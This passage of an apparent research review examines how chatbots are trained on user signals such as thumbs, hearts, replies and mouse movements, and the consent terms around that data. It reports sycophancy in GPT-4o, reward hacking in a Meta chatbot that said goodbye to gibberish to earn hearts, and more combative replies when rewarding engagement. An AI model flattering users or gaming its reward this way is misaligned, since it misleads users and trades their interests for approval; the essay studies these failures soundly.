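GPT-4o was also sycophantic before the April update. The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH cannot account for the whole problem, because it was fully available for only a few days, some of the conversations they describe began before its release, and the problem continued through the summer. OpenAI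 and some experts also dispute how far chatbots cause such crises.

The system prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. Lambert pointed out in the newsletter Interconnects that OpenAI had changed it as well as the model's weights. OpenAI said its emergency change to the prompt on Sunday night reduced much of the harm, so instructions could affect the flattery.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without these words and checked how each reward scored them. A reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles users could choose, gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit then spread to conversations where nobody had chosen that personality. That reward used no user feedback, so signals other than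 public ratings can also teach a model unwanted habits. Comparing flattering and plain answers in the same way would show how much higher the thumbs reward had scored flattery. Retraining the April model without the thumbs reward would show how much that reward had changed the model's behaviour.

### Flattery as a penalty, and the return of user signals

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training to reduce it. On a fixed set of conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. This time OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, using a random sample of answers, and found it was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

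These are large improvements, but OpenAI does not say whether it scored sycophancy by the same method in training and testing. If it did, any flattery the method missed would not have been penalized in training or counted in the results. GPT-5 also still uses signals from users, since the program that picks which of its models answers a request learns partly from which answers people prefer and when they switch models.

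Many users disliked the change and found GPT-5 cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In another memo, reported in December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" to achieve results such as topping Chatbot Arena's leaderboard. Schechner and colleagues write that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals. OpenAI told them that it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from having too much influence, and balanced the feedback with expert review and safety systems.

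When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model each day, according to Fortune (2026), but those users were devoted to it. Schechner and colleagues report that earlier, after GPT-5 came out, one user told Altman on Reddit that the strong bonds people formed with GPT-4o showed how well it had succeeded. Whether such attachment counts for or against a model depends on what the developer is trying to provide, as with Netflix's documentaries and silly films.

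OpenAI has also used feedback in a way that does not reward approval, by testing a model's accuracy on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. When it released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it reported that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations of this kind (Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026)).

A month later, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) described a broader check of this kind. The company takes past conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model, and checks the new reply for undesirable behaviour. It tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow their data to be used this way. Its estimates of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000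 might come out as 15. No user rates the new replies, so a model cannot improve its result through flattery. But OpenAI's announcement does not mention sycophancy among the behaviours it tracked, and because the method simulates only one reply at a time, it would not show how someone's view of a café, or of themselves, changed over weeks of encouragement.

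## Meta's chatbots: predicting reactions before rewarding them

Unlike OpenAI, Meta has published how much weight it gave users' reactions when training a chatbot and how the chatbot changed. Its researchers first trained models to predict how users would react to a reply, then used those predictions to improve the chatbot. They did this for the general assistant Meta AI and for the characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

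### One heart per thousand messages

A Meta AI user can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts as a feedback signal partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using Meta AI. When the share of messages a user gave hearts to on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. This doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep more users, since people who already like Meta AI may both send hearts and stay.

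The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, 10% of which had received hearts, to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. They counted replies without hearts as negative examples, although users leave nearly all good replies without a heart too. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten past versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests.

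They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
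| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but only differences between such scores are meaningful. Under the usual pairwise formula, raters would prefer the answer from the version without hearts about 52% of the time for a gap of 0.07 and 56% for a gap of 0.25.

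The new versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The version with the highest weight also showed obvious reward hacking. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again each time the user typed more. People often send a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

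But the goodbyes account for little of the increase in hearts. Even if the word "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, using it in 2.8% of replies instead of 0.72% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone. A developer who removed the goodbyes would still have to decide whether that tone was worth the loss of helpfulness.

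The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Han and colleagues relied on the other two rewards to make up for this. They suggest it might be better to reward predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness, so that a useless reply could not make up for it by being charming.

### Fifteen versions of a character

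Users of Meta's AI Studio can create characters by giving them a name, traits and instructions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the model behind these characters over 15 versions, eight of which it released to the public between August 2024 and March 2025.

After each release, the team collects conversations with the new version and removes private or unsafe material and near-duplicates. No single character can account for more than 3% of the sample. Paid annotators then choose the more engaging of two replies, and their choices train the main reward model. The team trains other models on users' behaviour to predict whether someone will give a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes. It uses the data and these models to train the next version, then compares that version with the current one in a week-long A/B test.

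The reward model needs fresh data because it goes out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices in 72.5% of the September comparisons but only 57.2% of October's. After the team added October's data, the October figure rose to 72.1%. The chatbot also benefits from fresh data. Training it on prompts from conversations with its latest version, which are close to on-policy, produced 10.6% more engagement depth than training on older prompts.

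Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engaged at all during the test, so it rises when regular users send more messages. Breadth is the average share of the test's periods in which a user engaged, so it rises if occasional users come back on a third day. The table also shows how often reward models rated the new version's replies above the old version's, on conversations from users and from internal testers.

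| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Preferred, users' conversations | Preferred, internal conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
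| 13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their figures show that only six did, because breadth fell slightly for version 8. Only four of those six had statistically significant gains on both measures. Version 9's entire 1.7% gain in breadth came from a new feature, pictures on request, rather than from better conversation.

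### What a thumb can really mean

The team also considered using predicted thumbs-up and predicted replies as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, but decided against it after finding four faults in the predictions. The examples below are invented.

When an early reply helps the conversation, the thumbs-up often comes on a later one. For example, someone asks a character to plan a birthday party, and the character asks how many guests are coming. The user answers, gets a good plan and gives the plan a thumbs-up. The question helped to earn that thumbs-up, but the log shows it only as a reply without one. A reward model trained on such logs will score a long answer based on guesswork higher than a short, sensible question. The drop in follow-up questions after training on hearts fits this pattern.

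Users also tend to give a thumbs-up to friendly goodbyes. A user who enjoyed an hour of trivia may give one to "Sleep well, champion!" but not to any of the quiz questions. The reward model then scores warm farewells and flattery too highly, a fault Nie and colleagues connect with ChatGPT's sycophantic update.

Some kinds of chat get more positive ratings than others, regardless of how good the replies are. Suppose users give equal numbers of ratings to romantic role-play and to requests for pictures, and 90% of the role-play ratings and 60% of the picture ratings are positive. A model that used only the kind of chat to make its predictions would still score a liked reply above a disliked one 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Hearts are also more common in some kinds of chat, so the 85% that Han and colleagues report probably overstates how well their model assesses replies.

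Finally, a user in a good mood who has just typed "haha, you're the best" may give the next reply a thumbs-up even if it is dull. The reward model can predict that rating from the user's message without learning anything about the reply.

A reward model that relies on the user's mood or the kind of chat gives little guidance when a developer compares several replies to the same message, because both are the same for every reply. The biases against questions and towards goodbyes are worse, because they lead the model to score one reply above another for a bad reason. Relying on the kind of chat can have the same effect if a reply changes it, for example by flirting with someone who only wanted a picture.

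### Version 12, and ranking instead of rewarding

Version 12 was released in November 2024. The reward model preferred its replies 70.7% of the time on users' conversations but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones, and depth fell in the A/B test. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model overrated. They now treat a large gap between the two rates as a warning, and aim for a preference rate of about 60% and no more than 65%.

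The evidence for the 65% limit is weak. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on users' conversations and were among the most successful. The gap between the two figures is a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. But one failure cannot establish either rule. The reward model also learned from annotators' choices, so version 12 is evidence that training too hard on any learned reward is risky, not evidence against user feedback in particular.

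Because of this failure and the four faults, the team uses predictions of whether a user will give a thumbs-up or reply only to help rank candidate responses. Models write several responses to a real user's message, and the team keeps the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold. The next version learns to imitate these responses. In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the model trained on annotators' choices.

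One round of ranking limits the harm a faulty prediction can do, because it can only choose among replies that a model already writes. Suppose 1% of replies say goodbye for no reason, and the reward model always ranks such a reply first. If the developer picks the best of four, the share of goodbyes among the chosen replies is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴ ≈ 3.9%

If the chatbot then imitates those replies perfectly and the developer repeats the process, the share rises to 15%, then 47%, then 92%. Ranking is therefore safer than direct optimisation only if there are few rounds or something corrects the errors between them. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four replies, but over many training steps, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In Meta's cycle for characters, annotators make new comparisons with each release and can mark down a habit before it spreads.

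### Chai's longer conversations

Chai Research had earlier been less hesitant to reward engagement. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had the chatbot write several replies, usually four, and send the one most likely to keep the user talking. This made conversations up to 70% longer. Star ratings were a less useful guide because 84% of them were the top score.

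In a month-long test, the team compared three reward models with having none.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back, so length was a poor measure even of what the company wanted commercially. Length also depends on things unrelated to what the chatbot writes. For example, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

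People may also keep writing because a chatbot has annoyed them, so rewarding a chatbot for getting answers can make it more combative. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested this with BlenderBot's public conversations. They chose the best of 20 candidate replies using different predictions of how the user would respond, all based on the same conversations and without asking users for ratings. When they chose the reply most likely to get an answer, the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Crowdworkers liked these replies no better than the original chatbot's. Choosing replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words cut the shares to 8.5% and 6%, and crowdworkers preferred these replies to the originals.

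### Is engagement a benefit?

Meta defends engagement by arguing that people know what is good for them. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that when people value something you think is bad, usually "they're right and you're wrong" (reported by 404 Media). Zuckerberg has also argued that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants around 15, and that AI will probably not replace meeting in person (quoted by FlowingData, 2025).

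Some research supports the claim that companion chatbots help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which chatbots temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did, and better than watching YouTube. In another study, daily texting with a human peer helped more than a chatbot did, though the pairs had first met in person.

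Critics doubt that engagement measures this kind of help. The newsletter After Babel calls Meta's companions "engagement optimization systems". *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the critics' strongest evidence. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a friendly relationship and others avoided one. At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People who talked to the friendly versions nevertheless felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people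 who talked to the unfriendly versions.

The participants followed a schedule, so the trial does not show how much they would have chatted by choice. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied people who chose how much to chat. They surveyed 439 users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Those who remained more engaged had slightly lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people. But the survey does not show whether chatbots had displaced friends or people with less company had turned to chatbots.

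Engagement is evidence that people want to come back, which fits Zuckerberg's argument but could also reflect habit or a lack of alternatives. A week-long A/B test is especially unhelpful because it measures a friendly chatbot's appeal while the chatbot is still new. Meta already assigns users to different versions at random, so it could keep some of them on those versions for several months and then ask each group how lonely they feel and how often they see their friends.

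## Ordinary replies in chat logs: feedback nobody was asked for

Users rarely click a heart or a thumb, and those clicks don't show what was wrong with an answer. But people who want a better answer usually have to explain what was wrong with the last one. Their replies are already in the chat logs, so a developer can collect this feedback without adding a button. The hard part is deciding which replies are feedback and what to change in response to each.

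### Chilli for six

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a vegetarian dinner for six and gets a bean chilli that serves four. The user writes "No, there are six of us", gets a recipe with larger quantities, and replies "Great, thanks. What should we drink with it?" The first reply is a complaint that includes the correction, and the second combines praise with a new request.

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted such replies into five kinds. One of the three researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats from the Chatbot Arena site. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, and about a third of those contained feedback.

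| Kind of feedback | Possible reply to the chilli recipe | Cases found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrasing the request | "Give me a vegetarian dinner for six people" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, there are six of us" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error only | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asking for something missing | "How long does it simmer?" | 24 |
| Praise or thanks | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

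Users rarely praise a chatbot because praise does little for them, while a correction may get them a better answer. They may also correct chatbots more now that chatbots can use the correction. Earlier researchers marked 48 errors in 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019 but found only 11 complaints or corrections.

### Asking a language model to label replies

Researchers can't read a million conversations by hand, so they give each one to a language model with a description of the five kinds of feedback. The model copies out any feedback it finds and labels its kind, and a short program discards any copied text the user did not write. The model needs the whole conversation because "there are six of us" is a correction after a recipe for four, but ordinary information at the start of a conversation.

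Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an open model, Mixtral, to find feedback in the hand-labelled conversations. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Its confidence ratings did not help, since it gave the top score more than 96% of the time. When they left out the five categories and asked only for signs of satisfaction, it flagged 693 passages, none of which matched the hand labels.

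Liu and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at naming the kind of feedback from 22% to 49% by giving it a prompt with worked examples. The model still found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The two people who labelled the same messages agreed well on which contained feedback (a kappa of 0.70), so most of the errors are the model's.

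Newer models probably do better, but politeness and sarcasm remain hard. Kongsilp had a 32-billion-parameter model write various reactions and later label them. It labeled about half of the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks as approval.

### How often users give feedback, and why

Liu and colleagues also labelled every message in 109 conversations. In the 34 sampled at random from WildChat, whose users mostly brought everyday tasks, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The figures for LMSYS were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25, but those conversations are less representative because Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in them.

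Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a lower figure in a much larger count. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, they had GPT-4o sort the messages in WildChat's million conversations. About 45% of messages after the opening request were praise or another attempt at the same request. The figure is lower partly because they counted a heavily reworded request as a new one. By either figure, such replies are far more common than thumbs ratings, which BlenderBot 3's users gave to about 4% of messages.

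Both studies found more feedback later in conversations. Long conversations come disproportionately from people who are still trying to get what they want, since someone who likes the first chilli recipe can stop there. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots get worse as a conversation goes on.

Liu and colleagues found little sign that complaints came from users whom the chatbot had refused to help. Fewer than 3% of answers were refusals, and refusals were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. Complaints followed requests that were slightly worse written than average in LMSYS, but not in WildChat.

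Praise is harder to interpret. In both collections it tended to follow slightly more toxic requests, partly because some users praise a chatbot for agreeing to do something it should refuse. In WildChat, however, the requests that led to praise were also the best written on average, perhaps because people were pleased when the chatbot did a difficult task well. A developer who rewards every response that users praise will therefore reward some that should have been refusals, along with good work.

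### Why it helped on short questions but not on hard ones

Don-Yehiya and colleagues took Mistral 7B, a small model not yet trained for conversation, and trained it on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. GPT-4 judged the trained model better than the original in 78% of comparisons. With the same number of randomly chosen chats, the figure was 75%. As with eBay's five-star translations, most of the improvement came from imitating another system's output, and the users' judgement added little.

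Liu and colleagues tried to use what complaints said, as well as the fact that someone had complained. They collected 20,000 conversations with complaints and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write a new answer to each original request. They gave it only the request in one version, and added the old answer and the complaint in another. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give the new answers. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen conversations, and also used KTO to train directly on praised and criticised answers.

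The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better.

| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
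| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on short questions but much worse results than using random requests on long ones. With LMSYS data, the complaints improved results on short questions for only one of the two models and again worsened them on long ones.

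Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Training on past failures may help only with easier tasks. Or training on complaints may teach a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which is useful when a question is vague but harmful when a long request already states what the user wants.

Suppose the user had answered the chilli recipe with "No onions, please". The new recipe would leave out onions, and the training example would pair it with the original request, which didn't mention them. The model would learn to leave onions out of vegetarian dinners, even for people who like onions.

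Another of their tests supports this second explanation. They had a reward model compare the two kinds of new answer for LMSYS. Given both the request and the complaint, it scored the answer written using the complaint higher 48% of the time. Given only the original request, it did so 19% of the time, because the complaint had moved the answer away from what the user first asked for.

### Preferences that belong to one user

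Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to avoid this by connecting each complaint to the person who made it. A language model summarised each user's past conversations in a short description, such as "likes numbers and evidence". The researchers had a small Llama model rewrite its own answers in response to users' complaints. They then trained it to prefer the rewritten answer to the original, given the request and the user's description.

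The test used later conversations from WildChat. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each user would prefer the model's answer to ChatGPT's original one.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites made in response to the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |

The complaints added nearly six percentage points when the judge considered a particular user's tastes, but only half a point on general requests. When the model also received a description of the user before answering, its score in the first test rose to 54.9%. These results fit Liu and colleagues' findings, because a complaint often reveals more about what one person wants than about what makes an answer good for everyone. Judging from their conversations, WildChat's users wanted different things,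 with 50% preferring long, informative answers and 36% preferring concise ones.

The method also relied heavily on filtering, not only on users' replies. It discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, and a further filter removed low-quality examples. Training improved the score for users' own conversations by 23.4 points with this filtering, but by only 2.5 without it.

In a separate experiment, simulated users told the model which step of a mathematical solution looked wrong, without correcting it. Training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the simulated users got the location of each mistake from people who had checked the solutions. A student asking for homework help often wouldn't know which step was wrong.

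### Different updates for different comments

The problem with "No onions, please" is that it should change some answers but not others. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, divide each reply into separate comments and decide how widely each should apply. Let V be the set of answers that fully satisfy the original request, and let V_c be the answers in V that also satisfy the comment c. Then

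- c is a "Fix" if V_c = V, so that every satisfactory answer already meets it;
- c is a "Spec" if V_c is a smaller part of V but not empty, so that only some satisfactory answers meet it;
- c is "Null" if it is unclear, unrelated or in conflict with the request.

"There are six of us" is a Fix, because the user had already asked for a dinner for six. "No onions" is a Spec, because a chilli with onions would also have been acceptable. "What should we drink with it?" is Null, because it is a new request and gives no information about how the recipe should change. In 15,000 samples of feedback from real conversations, fewer than a fifth of the comments were Fixes, more than 40% were Specs and nearly 40% were Null.

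The system, SLIFT, trains two small add-ons to the same language model. The first changes how the model answers by default and learns only from Fixes. It uses a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, which compares the model's word probabilities with and without the user's comment. The second learns from Specs. It takes the request and the first add-on's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change. For example, it might learn to suggest a milder chilli when the request mentions children.

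With Ministral, a 14-billion-parameter model, SLIFT raised the score on an instruction-following test from 65.9% to 69.7%. When Fixes and Specs went through the same add-on, the score rose only to 67.6%. When the second add-on had no examples of when to leave an answer alone, the score fell to 57.6%, below the original model's. Those examples therefore mattered more than separating the two kinds of comment.

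SLIFT's gains from real conversations were otherwise modest. Its answers to new requests from the same source beat the logged answers only about one percentage point more often than the original model's did. The reason may be that real feedback is poor training material. By another language model's assessment, 97% of the simulated feedback that Li and colleagues used elsewhere was relevant, specific and actionable, but only 50% of the real feedback was. Experiments with simulated users may therefore make learning from replies look easier than it is.

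A developer can also leave the shared model unchanged and adjust its answers separately for each person, as *UPSHIFT* (2026) proposes. The method assumes that users reply in order to get something better:

E[R(next answer) − R(previous answer) | the user gave feedback] > 0

Here R is the user's satisfaction with an answer, which nobody can observe. E is an average over many replies, so some individual answers may still get worse, for instance because the chatbot misunderstood.

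Liu and colleagues' data suggest that a chatbot's answer after a complaint is better than its previous one more often than not, though sometimes only just. Taking the complaint into account, their reward model scored the later answer higher 58% of the time in LMSYS, where most of the models were weak, and 74% of the time in WildChat. A developer who always treats the later answer as better will therefore often train the model toward the worse answer.

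### What the mouse gives away

Even people who don't reply move the mouse and look at the screen. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded both, with consent, while 59 paid workers asked chatbots 1,336 questions about topics they knew little about. The website logged the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where the person was looking about ten times a second. In about half of the tasks, people saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred.

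A model that used only the text predicted these choices 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Accuracy was 63% with mouse data but no gaze data, and 61% with gaze data but no mouse data. People tended to spend longer on the answer they liked and to read further into it. Mouse data was most useful for long answers, which people had to scroll through.

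A prediction that is right 63% of the time provides only about 0.05 bits of information if the two answers were equally likely to win. But people move the mouse whether or not they mean to give feedback, so a thousand comparisons would yield nearly 50 bits. In the earlier example, thumbs yielded at most 2.9 bits from a thousand replies with a 1% response rate.

The researchers then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences and had GPT-4.1-mini score their answers out of ten. Predictions from the text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and predictions that also used mouse data raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, although it had made the predictions slightly more accurate. Chang and colleagues suspect that noise in the webcam data caused the drop.

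Training on people's stated preferences gained only 0.11 points. This doesn't show that preferences predicted from mouse activity are more accurate, because the researchers used a different training method for the stated preferences and could give more weight to the most confident predictions.

Ordinary chatbot users see one answer at a time, don't have to spend a minimum time on it and may be reading on a phone. Reading time is also easy to misinterpret. Someone may linger over a chilli recipe because it looks delicious or because the quantities make no sense, so a chatbot trained to increase reading time could learn to write confusing answers.

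### When a small model learns on the job

These studies all trained a model once or a few times, while in Kongsilp's experiments a model kept learning from its users every night. In the shopping task, a simulated user asked for a product, the model searched a shop and tried to buy it, and the user reacted. When the model trained only on purchases that the shop's own scoring confirmed were good, its score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

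It did much worse when it judged its own attempts, even when it could read the user's reaction. In runs lasting a year, it peaked at about 52 on the sixth day, fell back to its starting level by the fourteenth and ended at 5. In shorter runs, designing its memory to protect earlier learning did not prevent the decline.

Kongsilp therefore used a separate, frozen model to judge the reactions. One version of this judge sometimes scored polite replies to failures as successes. On the first night, the model failed to buy a pair of loafers, and the user said, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The judge gave this reply the highest score. In three of the five runs, the model stopped buying anything after one to three such mistakes.

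An early mistake does so much damage because there are few examples at first. Of the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that model had never received any examples.

The next version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for approval, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of the five runs that used it scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although nearly all their training examples were still correct.

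The judge accepted only about two examples a day in these runs, compared with about 20 when the shop's scoring chose them. Having so few examples may have caused the decline, but some earlier runs had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this explanation by limiting the model to two confirmed successes a day.

Correct examples can also cover too narrow a range of tasks. In the customer-service test, about three-quarters of the confirmed successes concerned airlines, where the model already did best. The larger of the two models improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on phone-service tasks, which it was not trained on. These results are only suggestive, because the tests were small and there were three runs.

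The customers in that test couldn't see the database and thanked the agent even when it had failed, so even a perfect reader of their words would have accepted many failures. Kongsilp concludes that a developer should trust a user's judgment only when the user could check the result, and otherwise combine it with evidence from another source.

The user can see at once whether the chilli recipe serves six. But if it uses dried kidney beans and leaves out the hard boiling that makes them safe, "Great, thanks" is no evidence that the recipe is safe. A developer could train on the user's correction of the quantities and check the cooking instructions another way.

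Waiting can make it possible to check more results. Kongsilp proposes learning from later actions that people don't take out of politeness, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. These actions are still biased, as clicks are, and they arrive late.

### Who agreed to this?

WildChat's users knew they were exchanging their logs for free access, and Chang and colleagues' workers agreed to the cameras. Consent in commercial chatbots depends mostly on a setting. The table summarises the terms for two of the largest chatbots.

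| | ChatGPT | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on personal chats | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro | If the user allows it |
| How long the company keeps chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Five years if the user allows training, 30 days if not |
| Thumb given after opting out | May submit the whole conversation for training | May submit the whole conversation for training |
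| Private chats | No training | No training |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default, but a thumb may allow it |

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* is the source for ChatGPT's default and its rule about thumbs ratings. Temporary chats, ChatGPT's private mode, may stay on the company's systems for up to 30 days. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleted chats can remain longer if the company has already separated them from the user's account or needs them for security or legal reasons.

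Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* describes training on personal chats as something users choose to allow, while BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*, the source for the retention periods, describes it as something they can opt out of. How freely users choose depends partly on whether the setting is already on when they first see it. Rating a reply thumbs up or thumbs down is a separate ground for training. Anthropic keeps the related conversation for up to five years and removes the link between the feedback and the user's ID before using it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives the rule for business customers.

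Even if a user has turned training off, OpenAI may also use sessions from a special programme for cybersecurity work, and Anthropic may use chats flagged for a safety review to train models that enforce its rules.

The companies mainly argue that everybody benefits. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that real conversations make its models more accurate, safer and better at solving users' problems, and that it reduces personal information in the data before training. Anthropic says it doesn't sell the data or use it to profile people or advertise to them. Both let users opt out of training.

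The strongest privacy objection to the default is that users can't easily withhold the feedback in their ordinary replies. They can ignore a thumb button, but if they need a recipe for six and get one for four, they have to correct it. The correction also makes sense only alongside the rest of the conversation, which might mention a family quarrel or the illness of a guest who hasn't agreed to share that information. Liu and colleagues warn that training on such conversations could leak private information, and Chang and colleagues worry that their own results will encourage companies to track people's mouse and eye movements without asking.

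The thumb rule may surprise people most. A user who has turned training off and later presses thumbs-down on a bad recipe may be submitting everything they wrote before it, though they may think they are rating only one answer.

Courts can also override a company's promise to delete chats. In 2025, during a lawsuit brought by the New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that one user's post about this drew more than a million views. The order concerned evidence, not training, but a company can lose control only of data it has kept.

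Asking people to opt in would give them a clearer choice, but it would probably produce less data, and from a less typical group of users. Variety among users matters, as Jin and colleagues found when their model learned more from 1,268 people's conversations than from the same amount of data from ten people. A developer could limit these losses by giving people a reason to agree, as WildChat did, or by asking, when someone corrects an answer, whether the company may learn from that exchange alone.

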